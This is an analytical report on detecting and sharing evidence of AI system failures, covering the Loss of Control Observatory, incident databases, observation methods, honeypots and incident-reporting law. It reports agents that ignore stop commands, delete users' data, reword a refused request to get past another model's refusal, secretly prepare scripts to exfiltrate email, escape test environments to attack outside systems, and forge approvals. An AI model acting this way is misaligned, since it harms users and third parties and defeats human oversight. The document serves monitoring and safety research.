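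Pooling data across companies can reveal problems that extend beyond one product. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless vehicles it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. A developer with only a few such incidents might have blamed its own software or unusual circumstances.

### Medical AI

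Hospitals have much to gain from similar pooling, but they have far less evidence on how to do it. Naveed and colleagues, who reviewed 136 works on monitoring machine learning, cite another review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring how well AI performs in healthcare.

The necessary records are also more scattered. Waymo owns all its affected vehicles and knows which software each one runs, but the records for the invented program are split among the supplier, the hospital and perhaps another company. Leest and colleagues cite an analysis of medical incidents in which neglecting the wider system led to critical failures, so a registry that recorded only the model's output could leave out the cause.

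A useful registry could start by collecting three monthly numbers from each hospital: how many summaries each version produced, how many of those staff checked, and how many omissions they confirmed. The number checked is essential for comparing hospitals. Suppose one hospital checks all 24,000 of its summaries in a year and finds two omissions, while another checks 2,400 and finds none. The second hospital's result is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 800, which is 15 times the rate the first hospital found. A registry that ranked hospitals by reported omissions would penalise the first hospital for checking more summaries, and might discourage others from checking theirs.

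### What carries over to general-purpose models

The same statistics work for chatbots and AI agents. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers define a failure in advance, such as an unsafe tool call, and record each failure with the usual log details and the number of tool calls or hours of work. They believe engineers lack a shared collection of field records that links failures to this information. Public incident databases help engineers learn what kinds of failure occur, but they don't record how much the systems were used, so engineers can't calculate failure rates from them.

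Defining a failure is harder for a general-purpose model than for a car. Traffic law specifies when a car must stop for a school bus, and a camera can record whether it did. No comparable rule covers all the advice a chatbot gives about a marriage or a business plan. Monitoring will probably work best for narrow failures that somebody can verify, such as invented legal citations, deleted files or wrong drug doses. Some other failures, such as agents disobeying their users, may first appear in public posts.

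A provider that depends on deployers to learn what happened after its model answered may be less like Waymo than like a carmaker whose customers own the cars. NHTSA notes that makers of vehicles with driver assistance may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when investigators contacted it after a month.

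Shared models also weaken the assumption that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A deployer that uses a second copy of the model to check the first may therefore miss a mistake that both copies make, and record that use as free of failures.

Large providers have plenty of traffic, so recognising failures is the bigger problem for them. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, a fault with a rate of 1 in 100,000 occurs 100 times a day. If one affected user in 1,000 sends a report that the provider can recognise, the provider receives about three such reports a month. If the fault rate doubled, the cumulative sum would take more than four months to reach 5, and the fault would occur about 26,000 times in the meantime. If easier reporting raised the share of affected users who send such reports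 to one in 100, the delay would fall to about two weeks and the number of occurrences to about 2,600.

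## Using public reports and other outside observers

Some people who see an AI system misbehave tell the public instead of the provider. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that an Australian gym member's AI agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its own user got a place. The user apparently did not know until afterwards, and the agent apologised but could not restore the other member's position. The provider's logs might contain every step without showing an error, because the agent had completed its task.

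People without access to those logs can also compare products from rival companies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user whose coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. Gemini refused, so Claude Code presented the task as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. The user could see Claude's reason for changing the wording, while Google's logs would presumably contain the requests but not the reason.

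Outside observers can't see actions that an agent prepares but never carries out. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts, so only someone with access to its work could have discovered them.

### Why independence matters

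A provider that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product, compensate customers or answer to a regulator, so it has reasons not to look too hard and to wait before telling anyone. OpenAI employees noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour in the company's most advanced agents weeks before those agents escaped a training environment and launched cyberattacks in July 2026, according to a Guardian report relayed by Știrile ProTV in *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*. The public learned about those signs only after the attacks, but Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had noticed the attack on its systems before anyone knew the source.

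This does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. Early signs are hard to interpret, and a company that published all of them would mostly publish false alarms. But outsiders could not judge whether the company responded reasonably to warnings they never heard about. An independent observer can at least publish evidence without the provider's permission.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory works

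The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London organisation, runs the best-documented effort of this kind, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for evidence of "scheming", which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the system's users or developers want. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which involves either concealment or the pursuit of such goals, but not necessarily both. For example, an agent openly deleting files against instructions can count as an incident.

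The table shows how the researchers reduced the posts they collected between October 2025 and March 2026 to a list of incidents.

| Step | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find posts with an AI term, a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A fast, cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
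| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads the text and images and gives a score from 0 to 9 | 895 posts with at least 5 |
| Merging | Software and reviewers combine posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The researchers require an image or a link so they can see the interaction itself. A shared link opens the conversation on the chatbot company's site, so the person posting it can't alter the text. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they can show an agent working outside a chat window.

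The language model that pre-screens posts is instructed to keep any doubtful post, while the one that scores them is instructed to choose the lower of two possible scores and assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The researchers call the 183,420 posts "transcripts" in their summary, but pre-screening shows only that a post may be relevant.

A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, with ordinary explanations less plausible. However, the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility open to some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30.

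In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing like this.

The software merges posts about the same incident because a single incident can prompt many posts. In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, while she told it to stop. That incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software first groups posts with similar wording, then joins groups that mention the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts are at least slightly similar.

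The software can also group unrelated events. It put six posts about Claude deleting data into one group, but a review found that they described six separate events. The same review split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, which seems too many. The researchers themselves described two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list and one as a round-up of several companies' failures. The earliest post, from October 2025, appears to concern a database deletion that Fortune had reported in July. These mistakes change the total very little, but they show that the Observatory records the dates of posts, which can be months after the events.

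### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine language models with the experts' agreed scores. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that measures agreement beyond chance, penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' agreed scores. Claude's scores hardly changed across three runs on the same posts.

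The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, who seem to do worse than the model. The average of two experts' ratings is steadier than either expert's ratings alone, so a good rater should agree with the average more closely. The researchers also chose the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which makes its result look a little better than it would on new posts.

The bigger problem is that 52 selected posts are not enough to estimate how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. Only about 0.5% of the pre-screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave such a score to one irrelevant post in 400, about 460 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be false. Even if the model made no errors on 52 irrelevant posts, by the rule of three its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, far above the 0.25% in this example.

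A better check would be to pick 100 of the incidents at random, ask the people who posted them for the full records, and count how many incidents the records confirm. The researchers could also read a sample of the three million posts that pre-screening discarded, since their published validation covers only the scoring step. Because the scoring model comes from Anthropic, whose products appear in many of the incidents, they could also compare its errors across companies. Nothing in the results suggests that it favours Anthropic, but an observatory meant to be independent of providers should test for this.

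Genuine posts can still be hard to interpret. An agent that falsely claims to have saved a file may be deceiving its user, or it may have lost track of its work. In several of the published examples, an agent "admits" to a motive after its user confronts it. This is poor evidence, because a language model can invent an explanation that fits the accusation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can seldom show that an individual case involved scheming, and that incompetence may explain the most harmful cases.

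### What the rise in incidents means

The number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts about the subject.

| | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The increase is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause could be worse behaviour, wider use, more attention or the search method.

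Attention explains part of the growth. The 4.9-fold increase in incidents is roughly a 1.7-fold increase in relevant posts multiplied by a 2.9-fold increase in incidents per post. The regression gives growth of about 47% a month, and the coefficient reported after adjusting for the volume of posts implies about 27%. This adjustment removes only the effect of attention that produces more posts. If users learned from widely shared stories that a clear screenshot attracts an audience, more of their posts would meet the Observatory's standard of evidence, even with the same number of posts and the same behaviour.

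The search method may also have contributed to the rise. The search terms include OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, after the study period began, so posts that used only that name could not exist in the first weeks. Agents of this kind can also delete files and send messages, so they produce more of the incidents the Observatory counts. The researchers could test this by repeating the count using only product names that existed before October. The scoring model cannot explain the rise, since the same model scored posts from the whole period.

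Wider use is probably the most important rival explanation. Several popular agents and more capable models appeared during those months, and people gave them access to code, email and servers. If agent sessions also grew 4.9 times, agents were behaving no worse than before. Nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions there were, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot track changes in a model's tendency to scheme.

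Later counts make it look less likely that AI behaviour is steadily getting worse. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Many headlines reported the near doubling, but July's average of 9.9 a day was about the same as the 10 a day in the last month of the original study. The 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, only slightly above the previous peak, 10.5 in March.

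By 9 August the Observatory had counted 1,664 incidents. Press reports leave it unclear whether this total starts in 2025 or in January 2026, but either way the average since the study ended was at most about 9 a day. Changes in the models' behaviour are unlikely to explain why the count halved by June and doubled again by July. Something else, such as news coverage, the popularity of a particular agent or a change in collection, can evidently have effects that large. The figures therefore support the claim that people are reporting many more incidents than in October 2025, but they are weak evidence that the models behave worse.

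The individual cases are more useful than the total because they show that agents in ordinary use have ignored commands to stop, forged their users' approval and bypassed restrictions on what they could edit. A provider can look for the same patterns in its own logs and calculate how often they occur, since it also knows the number of sessions.

### Who notices and who posts

Before an incident reaches the Observatory, someone has to notice it, recognise that it is unusual and post evidence of it on X. Suppose agents misbehave 10,000 times in a month. If users notice half of the cases, recognise a fifth of those as unusual, post 2% of those on X and include a screenshot half the time, the Observatory can find 10. If users post 4% instead of 2%, the Observatory can find 20.

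These steps favour certain kinds of incident. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the cases in 2026. Developers often use agents, understand what the agents were supposed to do and already have an audience on X. A nurse or a bank employee may see an equally serious fault but be unable to publish a screenshot without breaking confidentiality. Many victims, such as the person who lost a place in the gym class, never see the system at all and so could not post the agent's conversation.

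The method also finds only deceptions that users discover. If agents became better at concealment, users would post fewer examples, and the count could fall while the problem got worse. The Observatory's count is reasonable as a minimum for the number of suspicious cases, but not as a measure of how common they are.

### Incident databases

Public incident databases cover a much wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database collects reports on subjects ranging from forged videos to robotaxis, and its entry numbers have reached at least 1,697. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that such collections rely heavily, and sometimes entirely, on news reports, and that an incident may take days, weeks or months to appear in them.

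News coverage favours events that are new, emotional or easy to measure, and harms that a victim can show to a reporter. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains a tracker that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents. That may reflect how often people use these systems to cause harm, but a forged video is also much easier to report on than a wrong entry in a hospital record.

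The database's editors also influence the numbers. They added 148 entries between May and July 2026, an average of 49 a month, compared with about 30 a month in June and July 2025. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters of entries as changes in the frequency of harm. He became interested in forged videos around Kosovo's elections, searched the local press for earlier cases and added a group of them. The 148 entries also include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake-warning failure from 2023.

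The email deletion shows that the AI Incident Database can be much slower than a search of social media. The deletion happened on 23 February 2026, and within 17 days people had written all 112 of the posts that the Observatory found about it. The database added the case in its batch for May to July, more than two months after the event. Only 11 of the 148 entries in that batch concern agents, cybersecurity and related misuse, while the Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. The two use different standards, so the higher count doesn't show that the Observatory does a better job, but anyone who relied on the database would hear about few of the agent failures that users describe online.

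The OECD's monitor shows that it is also hard to decide what to count. When newspapers reported the Observatory's July figures, the monitor created one entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for all 300 or more incidents. Another entry classifies job cuts at Barclays as an AI incident because, according to its AI-generated explanation, the bank had linked them to greater use of AI. The cuts may well have harmed people, but the technology did what the bank wanted. A total that counts these entries equally is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

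Each database entry has sources that a reader can check. Many entries describe people who never chose to use AI, and a search for chatbot screenshots would miss them. In one recent entry, automated moderation on the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images. Comparing several databases can also help estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them.

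### Twelve traces of a system out of control

Social media posts and news stories both depend on somebody noticing a problem. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces that an observer could find without waiting for a complaint. It uses techniques from open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. The paper, written through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, draws on published research and 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigations and AI safety.

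Bollinger and colleagues consider two ways of losing control of an AI agent. The agent may escape its environment and acquire resources, or an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed may gradually exceed its role. They give the second possibility priority because it requires only capabilities that current systems already have. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine repair task in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours.

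The table lists the twelve traces, with the paper's own ratings of how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Far more work than the task requires, or great sophistication in pursuit of a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
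| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections to outside systems, or copies on other servers | Low; high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting from its plans | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code collections, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in incident databases | High | Medium |
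| Weak security at suppliers, visible before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical habits, such as preferred web domains or cloud companies | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions, including actions nobody requested | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Bollinger and colleagues recommend starting with three methods. The first is to collect conversations that users share, as the Observatory does. The second is to combine public records about internet addresses, security certificates and hosting to detect an AI system that makes unexpected connections or copies itself. The third is to compare a system's reports to its operators with its actions. For example, an agent's report might list one repaired file when public records show that it changed 40.

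The case for collecting conversations is the strongest, because the Observatory has already produced usable leads this way. But Tommy Shaffer Shane, who helped create the Observatory, was the expert adviser on the Arcadia Impact paper, so its recommendation is not fully independent support for his approach.

The methods that depend on infrastructure look less practical for outsiders. Bollinger and colleagues are most enthusiastic about watching traffic to the few large cloud companies that run advanced models, since an agent that depends on such a model has to contact it for each step of its reasoning. They say none of their three methods needs cooperation from AI developers or national security agencies, but they also say that cloud companies and model vendors are the ones who can see this traffic. They rate unexpected connections as hard to observe without a regulator's access. An outsider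 can examine public address records, but usually can't tell from them which customer sent a request or why. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own computer doesn't need to contact a cloud company.

Similarly, outsiders can compare an agent's reports with its actions when it works in public, such as on an open software project. Inside a company, both the reports and the records of its actions are private. The interviewed experts considered excessive thoroughness one of the most useful signals, but it is hard to judge without knowing what the agent's user asked for. It is also common in harmless agents, so it would produce many false alarms.

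The ratings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Bollinger and colleagues say they have not validated their framework against real cases, because nobody has confirmed a case of the kind of loss of control they have in mind. Researchers could still test parts of it now by giving ordinary agents a mixture of harmless tasks and staged violations, releasing only the public traces, and measuring how many violations a separate team found and how often it accused a harmless agent.

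As an agent proves useful, people tend to check its work less and hand it decisions they never meant to give up. The paper suggests looking for this, and the suggestion deserves more attention than it gets in the list of traces. Even without understanding the model, an auditor can measure how often staff reject the agent's proposals and how long they spend reviewing them. If the rejection rate falls from 10% to 1% but the agent still makes mistakes as often, the staff are probably no longer checking properly.

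### Decoy servers and websites as sensors

A third party can also detect attackers itself by running a "honeypot", a decoy server put on the internet for attackers to find. The server contains nothing of value and serves no customers, so anyone who tries to break in is at least suspicious. Honeypots therefore largely avoid the base-rate problem that providers face when they search millions of ordinary conversations for misuse.

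The server's owner needs a test to tell which intruders are AI agents, since simple automated programs also attack servers in great numbers. For example, the server can display a harmless request in plain English that an agent might understand and follow but a simple program would ignore. Response times are another clue, because a language model may take longer than a fixed program but less time than a person.

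If agents are rare among the intruders, even a good test will mostly flag simple programs, so the owner should combine tests that make unrelated mistakes. These two tests may make the same mistake, because a person who pastes the server's messages into a chatbot might pass both without being an autonomous agent.

Even an accurate decoy detects only agents that attack unfamiliar servers. It can provide early evidence that criminals have begun to use such agents, but it can't detect an agent that deletes the records of the organization using it. It also won't usually reveal which provider's model an attacking agent uses, or whether a person ordered the attack.

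Ordinary websites see a far broader range of behaviour, including agents that shop, book appointments and fill in forms, but they also have human visitors and must tell the two apart. The simplest method is for agents to identify themselves, but any program can give a false name. A digital signature is more reliable because the site can check it against a key that the agent's operator has published. The signature proves which operator sent the agent, but not what the user asked it to do.

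If an agent doesn't identify itself, a site has to rely on behaviour, such as how quickly a visitor moves through its pages. Bollinger and colleagues give inhuman speed and round-the-clock activity their lowest rating for value because these signals are so easy to mimic. People who use screen readers or privacy software may also behave unlike other visitors, so a site that treated every unusual visitor as an AI agent could lock out disabled customers.

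A website can reduce this harm by using uncertain signals to count suspected agents rather than block them. It should record declared, verified and suspected agents separately, because a rise in declared agents may mean only that more developers have started to identify their products. It should also record what each agent did. The operators of a booking site learn very little about failure from a count of 20,000 agent visits, but they have something specific to investigate if the records show that agents cancelled other people's reservations in 300 of those visits. The gym would also have had something specific to investigate if its booking system had recorded which visitor changed the waiting list.

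## Passing findings between companies and to authorities

A booking site that catches AI agents cancelling other people's reservations can block them, but only the agents' provider can correct the fault everywhere else. A fraudster banned by one provider can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. The booking site and the provider both have to pass on what they know, which may expose their customers or themselves.

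### What one organisation can give another

| What the sender shares | What the receiver can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators, such as a web domain, a network address or the exact text of a repeated prompt | Search its own logs and block matches within minutes | Little about the sender, but innocent people may share the address |
| A description of behaviour, such as the order in which an operator makes requests | Build a detector that still works after the operator changes addresses | How the sender detects misuse, and a method that others could copy |
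| Account identifiers in protected form | Check whether it has the same customer | A named person, to a company that person may never have dealt with |
| A confirmed incident, with its cause and remedy | Test its own system for the same fault | The sender's mistakes, which customers may use in court |

Technical indicators are the quickest to use but also go out of date the fastest. When Anthropic banned the accounts that it says were collecting training data for Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to others, so a list of the banned accounts would have been little use to a competitor. The text the operators' system inserted into every request would probably have stayed useful longer.

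Companies can protect an account identifier with a hash function, which turns an email address or phone number into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, so two companies can find the customers they share without exchanging a readable list. But there are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds and match each string to its number. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not a receiver who holds the key. Another method, private set intersection, reveals only the identifiers that both companies submit.

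Sharing findings also spreads mistakes. In the earlier example of a two-stage screen, human reviewers correctly identified about 77 offenders a day and mistook about 10 innocent users for offenders. If the provider sent that list to five competitors and each banned every match, the innocent users could lose access to six services instead of one. Each company might also take the others' bans as confirmation of its own. As with other links between accounts, a match should lead to a review, not directly to a ban. The sender should state its evidence and tell every receiver when it reverses a ban.

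### The voluntary channels

Leading laboratories share findings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that describes the arrangement in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws in models (including jailbreaks, ways round a model's safeguards), threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their detectors or testing their own models.

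This narrow scope keeps the information relevant but excludes much of what wide-area monitoring finds. For example, the studio that ran thousands of fake personas on dating apps would not clearly fit any of the three categories, because nobody attacked the model and the harm was ordinary fraud.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to prepare test data and guidance on dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, and it plans to invite other frontier companies to take part. The Forum reports that sharing has improved members' safety but does not say how many items they shared or attacks they stopped as a result.

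MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a scheme open to more contributors. Anyone can submit an incident through its public site, and a community of trusted contributors receives anonymised data, according to MITRE. SecurityWeek reports that organisations are considered for membership of that community after they submit an incident.

The scheme's common format builds on STIX 2.1, a standard that security teams already use to describe attacks. A STIX file lists separate objects, such as an attacker, a piece of malware and a web domain, and how they are related, so the receiver's software can load the domain into a detector. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) says that defenders also benefit from details of the affected AI components, systems and users, and of how the incident was detected. The format suits attacks better than faults. If a program leaves allergies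 out of patient summaries, there is no attacker or suspicious domain to list, and a useful report would need to include the number of summaries the program had written.

Many industries also have an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects warnings from its members and redistributes them. The White House proposed one for AI in July 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA did not know of a completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). IT-ISAC, the information-technology industry's centre, argues for using the existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. This would be faster because they already have members and procedures, but AI faults that are not security problems might not clearly fall within their scope.

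In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services will share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). This should help hospitals and banks repair their software, but sharing vulnerabilities is a different task from sharing evidence that the AI systems themselves are faulty or being misused.

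Anyone can read published threat reports, including small deployers that belong to no forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that hostile actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one company's report can describe the part of a scheme that another company could not see. But these reports often come late. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, covers activity that the company disrupted as early as December 2025. Offenders can read the reports too, so companies have to leave out details that they could share privately.

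### A warning that led to a discovery

Companies seldom say whose tip began an investigation. Anthropic lists "intelligence partners" among the sources of its leads but gives no specific case. The clearest public example of one company's finding helping another comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although the finding was shared in a public announcement rather than a private tip.

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 21 July the two companies jointly attributed it to OpenAI's models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations,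 in one case as early as April. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the Hugging Face attack prompted the review.

The useful information for Anthropic was that an agent in a security test had reached the internet and attacked a real company. Anthropic could search its records for that behaviour even when the model, test and victim were different. A list of network addresses from Hugging Face would probably have matched nothing in those records.

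### What the law requires

A few laws require companies to report the most serious incidents. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. It draws on CounselStack's copy of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and on *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide to the EU's high-risk rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is the source for the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act. The code of practice sets its own deadlines in Measure 9.3.

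| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Providers that signed it | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach, to which the model contributed | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
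| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk duties postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread or very severe cases | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
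| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services |

None of these rules covers the ordinary case of a user who tells a chatbot that he plans to hurt someone. Providers mostly decide for themselves whether to report such threats to the police.

Article 73 has the widest reach, since "high-risk" includes software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early-warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. Companies expected it to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's "Omnibus", a package of amendments, delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from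 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027. If the program that omits allergies counted as a medical device, Article 73 would not apply to its supplier until August 2028, though medical-device law has its own reporting duties. The duty on general-purpose models remains in force.

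The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill from July 2026, would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

### What the definitions leave out

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Lawmakers also wrote the definition for finished systems, before they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the attack on Hugging Face would not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice therefore add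 serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain this. It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, because it covers models placed on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and the clearest legal ground for a report was that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly during the incident.

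California's definition is narrower. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the category for catastrophic risk requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A state official told a hearing in August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers of such models in January 2026.

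Parts of California's AI law may soon change. Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Deadlines and the speed of attacks

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, one every 22 seconds. At that pace, they could take another 3,900 actions within California's 24-hour reporting limit, 11,700 within New York's 72 hours and 58,700 within 15 days. The whole attack was shorter than the five days that the EU code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

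A shorter legal deadline would not have stopped it, because a regulator usually cannot switch off an agent. The company under attack, the provider and the cloud host can act within minutes, so the urgent message has to go directly between them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes incident response, which happens in real time, from reporting, which informs an authority afterwards. A reporting deadline of several days is reasonable if the report is meant to help the authority recognise a pattern or decide whom else to warn.

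Late discovery can delay a report by much more than the deadline does. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 strangers' computers. A deadline counted from discovery would have started running months after the earliest of the three incidents. Counting from discovery also gives a careless company more time to report than a watchful one. LawAI therefore recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

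The Forum warns that tight deadlines lead to unreliable reports, because finding a root cause takes time. But a first notice does not have to include the cause. Article 73 offers a sensible compromise by allowing an incomplete report first and the rest later. California lets developers amend their first report if they learn more, but does not require them to.

### What discourages sharing

Competition law makes rivals cautious about exchanging information, because doing so can be a step towards coordinating their business. The Forum addresses this by setting in advance which subjects companies may share information about and how they may use it. This works well for jailbreaks but less well for lists of banned users, which could look like an agreement to refuse the same customers. Privacy law is also an obstacle to sharing these lists, since a hashed email address can still count as personal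 data. Companies can share descriptions of behaviour more freely, because these largely avoid both problems.

Liability and publicity are harder to deal with. A company that describes its own fault gives evidence to anyone the fault harmed and risks its reputation, while a competitor that stays silent does not. Legislators have offered some protection. California exempts reports from its public-records law, and the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. LawAI raises a stronger option, a "safe harbour" that protects those who report from sanctions, as in aviation. But a company could then behave recklessly and report itself to escape punishment. A narrower version could lower penalties for prompt and complete reports and leave victims free to sue.

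Definitions differ even among people who want the same information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is; its own definition includes near misses. The Institute for Security and Technology has placed all of the summer's incidents at level 2 of its warning scale, including the one it considers most concerning. In that case, a British government test in which several indicators converged, an agent invented online identities to push malicious code into a software project. The institute says other analyses of the incidents have either been very alarmist or greatly played down their severity.

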